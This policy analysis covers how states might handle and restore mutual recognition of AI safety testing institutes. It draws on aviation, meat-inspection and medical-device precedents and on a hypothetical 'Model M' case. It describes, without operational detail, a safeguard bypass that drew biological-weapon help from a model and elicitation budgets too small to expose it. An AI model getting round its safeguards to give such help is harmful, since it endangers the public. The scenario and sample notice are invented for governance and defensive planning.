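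The FAA commissioned an international review in April 2019. Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) dates the review's formal charter to 1 June. According to Bellamy (2019), the team came from the FAA, NASA and the authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Europe, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The team reported on 11 October.

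The team found that the certification documents had not evaluated MCAS as "a complete and integrated function", Reuters reports. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design, and that those specialists knew too little about the system. The team also found signs that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on employees who approved design changes on the FAA's behalf. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the FAA was too little involved to assess Boeing's proposals properly. The fault therefore lay partly in a product that had changed after the analysis and partly in weak assessment, and State A might find the same mixture with Model M.

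Authorities let the aircraft fly again at different times.

| Authority | Grounded the MAX | Allowed it to return | Days after the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 | 0 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | 20 January 2021 | 63 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 | 70 |
| China | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 | 379 |

Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023. Canada and the EU each ran their own test flights and added conditions, such as letting pilots disconnect a stall warning that was sounding in error. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, had told the European Parliament in September 2019 that his agency would approve Boeing's changes itself instead of delegating the work to the FAA. In early 2021 he said it would also examine other American designs more closely. AviationPros' *International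 Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the joint review a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy among regulators.

Close partners could therefore reject an American judgement in public and still work with the FAA. Europe kept its aviation safety agreement with the United States and went on using FAA findings for other products, but it checked more of the riskiest work itself. The FAA made this easier by commissioning the review and inviting its own critics to join.

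State A should not count on the same response from State B. Two crashes had made the MAX's hazard obvious, whereas State A would be asking State B to act on a forecast. The FAA also had a strong reason to cooperate, because Boeing could not sell the aircraft abroad unless other authorities accepted it. State B may feel less pressure if its developers earn most of their money at home. The order in which authorities grounded the MAX and let it return also does not show which of them was most careful. China was first to ground it and slow to let it return, but it was in a serious trade conflict with Washington at the time, so outsiders cannot easily separate caution from politics.

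### Britain's access to American models

In September 2026 AISI lost early access to new American models, although there is no public evidence that it had accused a US agency of poor testing. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day.

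Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) links the request to growing concern in Washington about cybersecurity. A senior US official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and also gave a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, and said it was working with the government to widen access as quickly as possible.

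On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, and credited private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (summarised in Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). According to The Straits Times, the US government and the two companies did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two press reports. The interruption was probably longer, because Anthropic had withheld its model before the first report appeared.

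The episode was short and does not look like retaliation. But because AISI depends on developers' goodwill for access, a request was enough to cut it off. State B could cut off State A's institute even more easily if the two were already in dispute. A recognition agreement should therefore require both sides to keep providing access during disputes.

### How allies read the June order

When the United States cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, most allied leaders objected to how Washington had done it, not to the idea of restricting a dangerous model. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said it was a "good thing" that US officials recognised the danger but called their response "strictly nationalist", according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*. He also promised more money for French AI. A European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier,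 said that Europe was a trusted partner, and the Commission argued that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Bertuzzi (2026), *AI takes centre stage at G7*.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder. He said that "nobody has done anything wrong in the situation" but that it would be wrong not to diversify (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset".

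Analysts disagreed about the motive for the order. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) treats it as the arrival of a long-feared "kill switch" and a deliberate move against users outside the United States. In *The Anthropic episode*, the legal scholar Théodore Christakis argues that the order singled out foreigners because of the legal powers available. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, including Americans. When that failed, export control was the strongest power they could use immediately, and it covers only foreigners' access.

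His argument is persuasive about Europe, though it relies on press accounts of what officials wanted. He still criticises the secrecy and the failure to warn allies. Because the government published little of its evidence, each ally had to guess the reason, and many assumed the worst. State A can avoid this by giving State B its reasons on the day it acts.

The order also disrupted other cooperation. It came as Brussels was preparing to join Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on supply chains for AI chips and minerals. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey report in *Access is Not Safety* that the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO gained access to Mythos 5 on 2 June and lost it ten days later. Ferren argues in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* that allies need such tools to protect their power and water systems, some of which serve American bases. CEPA's lesson for allied governments is that Washington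 can use access to AI as an instrument of foreign policy.

It is less clear that many customers will leave. Birchall (2026), in *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'*, found few credible European alternatives. In a survey by CUDO Compute, which sells cloud computing and so has an interest in the subject, 46 per cent of British organisations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in home markets, but 43 per cent said cost and performance mattered more than sovereignty. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want mid-sized economies to build advanced models together, but note that Europe has only about a tenth of America's working AI computing capacity. Governments may need many years to change supplier, even if they announce the change within days.

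### The lapse between the EU and Switzerland

Recognition can also end without any complaint about testing. The EU and Switzerland had recognised each other's medical device certificates since 2002. When the EU replaced its rules, the two sides had to update their agreement before the new rules applied on 26 May 2021. The European Commission would not agree to the update without progress on a broader treaty on Swiss-EU relations. The Swiss government abandoned talks on that treaty on the day the new rules applied, and recognition for medical devices lapsed.

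The Commission stopped accepting medical device certificates from Switzerland, including those already issued. Swiss manufacturers had to appoint representatives inside the EU and change their labels. Their trade association estimated the initial cost at about 114 million Swiss francs, and 75 million a year after that. Switzerland continued to accept EU certificates because its hospitals needed the devices. In 2022 its parliament told the government to prepare to also accept devices approved outside Europe, such as those cleared in the United States.

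The Commission could fairly say that the old agreement no longer matched EU law. But Swiss testing had not suddenly become worse, and the Commission had tied a technical update to a political negotiation. State A and State B therefore have another reason to keep test methods out of the treaty. If State A suspends State B's institute during an unrelated quarrel, State B will probably assume that the quarrel is the real reason.

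### Giving notice

State A should tell State B privately before it tells the public, but only a few hours before, because the restriction cannot wait for a diplomatic exchange. The two institutes should speak first because their staff can discuss the result without defending a government. State A should send a written notice the same day, well within the fifteen days the EU–US agreement allows. It should include evidence from the start, given Elwell's complaint that other authorities had sent no data.

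The notice should report what State A's institute found and leave the cause open. On the first day, State A can accurately write, "Our institute obtained a different result from the current version." It should not write, "Your institute failed to detect uplift," which may be false because the certified version may have had none to detect. State A also should not promise that State B's institute is blameless. If it later decides to contest that institute's competence, it should send a separate notice, so that State B does not mistake a safety measure for an accusation.

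| Evidence | How State A should share it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, host, settings and success rate | In the written notice | State B needs these to begin its own test |
| The bypass, the answers and the stage of weapons work | In person, with cleared testers | The developer needs the details for a repair, but a leak could help an attacker |
| Tasks reserved for later tests | After the developer has frozen the model | Training on the tasks would spoil the results |
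| Intelligence about possible attackers | Only if State B can act on it | Sharing it may expose a source |

State A should send a shorter warning to any other state that recognises the same certificate, because that state is relying on the same finding and may have users at risk.

The public will notice a restriction as soon as Model M stops working, so State A has to announce it that day. The announcement can give the general reason, the services affected and the date of the next review. If the weights are public, it may be safer to leave out the type of weapon at first. State A should say more immediately if people need to protect themselves, for instance if DNA suppliers have to check recent orders, or if the bypass is already circulating.

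After private notice, a fixed date for publishing a fuller account would keep the problem from staying secret indefinitely. Roche gave the German authorities and Infineon 137 days before he published the chip flaw. State A could propose 90 days, since the restriction already protects most users, and publish sooner if the developer repairs the model. It should not publicly blame the institute before the retest grid is complete.

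A first notice, sent over a secure channel, might read as follows. The test results are invented.

> **Notice of a restriction on Model M**
>
> Today State A limited access to Model M to approved laboratories because our institute has found that the version now in public use can give substantial help with one stage of making a biological weapon. Two teams tested this version with its safeguards on and used a bypass to obtain the help, one in 11 of 100 attempts and the other in 9 of 100. Specialists judged the answers correct. No other model we tested helped nearly as much. We have not yet run a trial with human participants, so we do not know how far this help would take someone in practice. We have not tested the version that your institute certified, and we do not know why our results differ from yours. This notice does not contest your institute's competence, and we continue to accept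 its other findings. If later evidence changes our view, we will tell you in a separate notice. We ask you to have the developer preserve the certified and current versions, their safeguards and all test records. We invite your cleared testers to our institute within 48 hours, where we will show them the bypass and the full results. We welcome any evidence that we are wrong. Our public statement today will announce the restriction without describing the bypass or criticising your institute. We will review the restriction in 14 days and would like to publish a joint account within 90 days.

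## Restoring recognition

State A has to decide separately whether to end the restriction on Model M and whether to end any suspension of State B's institute, because either the model or the institute's testing could be fixed without the other. What State B has to show depends on why its institute missed the uplift.

### What each cause requires

If the developer changed Model M after the test, somebody has to assess the current version with its present safeguards and try the bypass that State A found. State B's institute can do this, since nobody has found fault with its work. The developer may also have a quicker option. It could go back to serving the certified version while the institute tests the new one, because the certified version scored only 36 per cent in the changed-model pattern of the retest grid, even with today's best method.

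If State B's institute missed the uplift because it used a weaker elicitation method, returning to the certified version of the model would not help, because that version would be dangerous too. Both institutes would have to adopt the stronger method and retest every model they had cleared with the old one. State A could accept new findings from State B's institute as soon as that institute used the stronger method, and could restore recognition of each older certificate once the model passed its retest.

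If State B's institute tested poorly, State A needs evidence that the institute has corrected the fault in its daily work. A revised manual is weak evidence of that. The logs of recent assessments should show, for example, that testers now raise the computing budget when scores are still rising. Until then, State A's own institute or a joint team has to assess the repaired Model M, because State A is not accepting new findings from State B's institute.

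### Brazilian beef, 2017 to 2020

The United States lets a country export meat to it if that country's inspection system protects the public as well as the American one does. On 18 March 2017, after a run of violations, the Food Safety and Inspection Service of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) increased its checks on all Brazilian meat. It refused entry to 11 per cent of the fresh beef, according to USDA's *Perdue* (2017). The main reasons were abscesses and banned tissues such as blood clots and bone. On 22 June, USDA suspended fresh beef imports from Brazil until the country took corrective action that the department found satisfactory.

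FSIS's *Final Followup Report of an Audit Conducted in Brazil* (2020) lists serious problems that remained when American auditors visited in June 2019. At three of the seven slaughterhouses they visited, inspection could not ensure that only clean, sound carcasses passed. Five of the seven had weak controls on the tissues that can carry mad cow disease. Two government laboratories tested only part of a meat sample if it weighed more than their method prescribed, so they could have missed dangerous bacteria in the rest.

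Brazil replaced about 83 circulars and memoranda with a single set of rules and retrained its inspectors. The auditors returned in January 2020 to see whether people followed the new rules. They watched carcasses being examined and, at the laboratories, checked records showing that staff now divided oversized samples, tested both parts and recorded the weight of the second. State A could check State B's institute in much the same way, by watching an assessment and reading the logs of others.

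The auditors found no remaining deficiencies, and the United States lifted the suspension on 21 February. But they had visited only eight of the 28 plants certified to export. If three of the 28 had still been deficient, a random sample of eight would have missed all three about 35 per cent of the time. FSIS was partly protected against this because it still inspected meat at the border. State A has no second check like this on a model unless it repeats some assessments itself.

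During the suspension Brazil could still sell the United States raw pork and canned, dried or cooked beef. In a letter about a petition, FSIS (2020) says it relaxed the extra checks on these products as Brazil sent evidence of corrections and border results came in. From August 2018 it cut examinations of raw pork from 50 per cent of the product to routine levels, and examinations of canned products to 50 per cent.

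The campaign group Food & Water Watch filed the petition, asking for Brazil to be removed from the list of eligible countries. It argued that examining all Brazilian meat at the border undermined the system of relying on foreign inspection. That objection has some force, since a state that retests everything is not really recognising the other country's inspections. But as a temporary measure, the checks gave FSIS the evidence it needed to relax them.

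When FSIS began accepting fresh beef again, it took only beef from cattle slaughtered on or after 21 February 2020. State A should similarly restore recognition only for assessments that State B's institute makes after correcting its method, and require retests of models the institute assessed earlier.

### Aviation downgrades

The FAA assesses whole national oversight systems. It puts a country in Category 1 if its aviation authority meets the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, and in Category 2 if it does not. A downgrade is therefore more like a decision to distrust State B's whole system than a decision about one institute.

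After the FAA downgrades a country, that country's airlines already serving the United States may continue at current levels under closer surveillance, but generally may not add or change services, according to the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*. US airlines must also stop selling seats on those carriers' flights under their own names, as the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021) explains.

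| Country | Downgrade | Return to Category 1 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 31 January 2014 | 8 April 2015 | About 14 months |
| Mexico | 25 May 2021 | 14 September 2023 | Nearly 28 months |
| Thailand | 1 December 2015 | 22 April 2025 | Nearly 9 years and 5 months |

India had a chance to correct its faults before the downgrade. A minister's answer in the Rajya Sabha (2014), the upper house of India's parliament, records that the FAA audited the Indian authority in September 2013 and returned in December to check what the authority had done. The FAA audited it again in December 2014, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Foxx Announces Improved Aviation Safety Rating for India* (2015) announced the improved rating the following April.

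Mexico had more help. American specialists visited several times over two years to work on the faults, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). Such help probably speeds recovery, but the FAA then had to judge corrections it had helped to make. If State A's institute trains State B's testers, a third institute should do part of the final check, because the first two would share blind spots.

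Most of Thailand's nearly decade-long wait to regain FAA Category 1 status came before the final assessment, which took about five months. *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025), from the Thai aviation authority, CAAT, dates the start of that assessment to November 2024. The FAA identified 36 faults, made its last check in March 2025, and signed a record with CAAT that all of them were resolved. One cause of the downgrade was a shortage of technical officers, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025), and training specialists takes time. Under a policy statement in the Federal Register (2022), a downgraded country may ask for a reassessment, but the statement sets no date by which a downgrade must end.

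Improvement may not last. The FAA put Thailand in Category 2 when it first rated the country in 1996. Thailand rose to Category 1 in 1997 and kept that rating through two reassessments before the 2015 downgrade. When India regained its rating, the aviation consultant Kapil Kaul warned in Business Standard that its weaknesses might reappear without a fundamental restructuring. State A therefore has reason to keep checking State B's institute after restoring recognition.

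### Three ways to end a suspension

The United States decided by itself when to readmit Brazilian beef and when to restore each aviation rating. Under the EU–US recognition agreement, a suspension lasts until both parties agree on the assessment body's future. This gives both parties a say but still favours State A, which can prolong the suspension by doing nothing.

It also favours State A's own developers, who may lobby for delay. When Brazilian beef returned, the American cattle producers' association raised concerns about foot-and-mouth disease and Brazil's record at the border (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2020). The concerns may have been sincere, but the association's members also compete with Brazilian beef.

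A suspension that expires unless State A renews it with reasons favours State B, because State A has to justify each renewal. The reasons should refer to particular faults that remain uncorrected, or State A could repeat the same ones every six months. Expiry also creates a safety risk, since an official could restore recognition just by missing a deadline.

The FAA can drop a country from its safety assessment list after four years without relevant flights or significant contact, but the country does not regain Category 1. It needs a new assessment when one of its airlines applies to serve the United States. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024) proposed cutting the four years to two, partly because a long listing can seem to penalise a country unfairly. The FAA therefore does not rely on old evidence either to keep a country listed or to restore its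 rating, which is sensible for AI testing too.

Letting an outside body decide favours the state with better evidence, and is most valuable to a small State B with little bargaining power. Delay still helps State A if the suspension continues while the body deliberates. State A may also resist being told to trust an institute, since its residents would bear some of the harm if the institute missed something again.

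For weapons findings, once the joint technical team has confirmed a fault, the best default seems to be a suspension that expires after six months unless State A renews it and names the faults still open. Each renewal would also last six months. The joint team would settle any disagreement over whether State B had corrected a fault. Both governments should sign the list of faults at the start, so that State A cannot add new conditions whenever State B meets the old ones.

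### Returning in stages

In June 2026 the United States let trusted cyber defenders use Mythos 5 again before it let the public use Fable 5 with a new filter. State A could bring back Model M in a similar way and add stages for the institute.

| Stage | Who can use Model M | What State A accepts from the institute | What has to happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited users | Approved laboratories and companies | No new findings | Two teams fail to reproduce the bypass on the repaired version |
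| Closer monitoring | The public, while the developer reports attempts to get weapons help | No new findings | Monitoring shows no new bypass, and the institute corrects every fault on the list |
| Repeated assessments | The public, with ordinary monitoring | Findings that State A has repeated | State A finds no miss in 20 assessments |
| Full recognition | The public | New findings, without a repeat test | State A continues to repeat a few each year |

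Twenty clean results would let State A say with 95 per cent confidence only that the institute wrongly clears a dangerous model in less than about 14 per cent of its assessments. If this miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no miss in 20 assessments is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 14 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 5 per cent, State A would need 59 repeated assessments without a miss. These would take more than two years if done one at a time at two weeks each.

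The calculation assumes that State A's own tests catch every miss and that the 20 assessments are typical of the institute's future work. It also counts safe models, which the institute cannot wrongly clear. If only two of the 20 models are dangerous and the institute catches both, its miss rate among dangerous models could still be as high as 78 per cent.

State A can get better evidence by adding models it already knows are dangerous, without telling the institute which they are. Medical laboratories face similar blind tests. If the institute caught ten of these in addition to the first two, the upper limit on its miss rate would fall to about 22 per cent. That still leaves room for serious mistakes, so State A should keep repeating assessments after full recognition.

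### How the case of Model M ends

Suppose the retest grid points to poor testing on day 30, and State A suspends State B's institute on day 50. By day 80 the developer has added a new filter. The two teams that found the uplift try the bypass another 100 times each, and it never works. The true success rate could still be about 1.5 per cent per attempt, so a persistent user might get through. The developer agrees to block accounts that keep trying. State A allows approved companies to use the model from day 90 and the public from day 150.

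On day 110 the joint team reports that the institute had routinely stopped its tests while scores were still climbing. State B accepts this finding, and State A drops its proposal to remove the institute from the list permanently. The institute adopts larger testing budgets, and State A's testers watch it carry out a full assessment. The institute then retests the 20 other models it had certified and finds that it had wrongly cleared two, which State A restricts.

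By day 200 the joint team has confirmed that the institute corrected every fault on the list. Four teams from State A repeat the 20 new assessments over the next ten weeks and find no further misses. The institute also catches all ten dangerous models that State A included as a blind test. On day 280 the joint committee restores recognition for new findings, and State A keeps the right to repeat five assessments a year.

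The suspension has lasted 230 days, about half as long as India's downgrade. A single institute with one main fault should be easier to correct than a national aviation authority, but State A would be wise to plan for a longer suspension. On day 300, State B's institute certifies a new model, and State A accepts the certificate without retesting the model.
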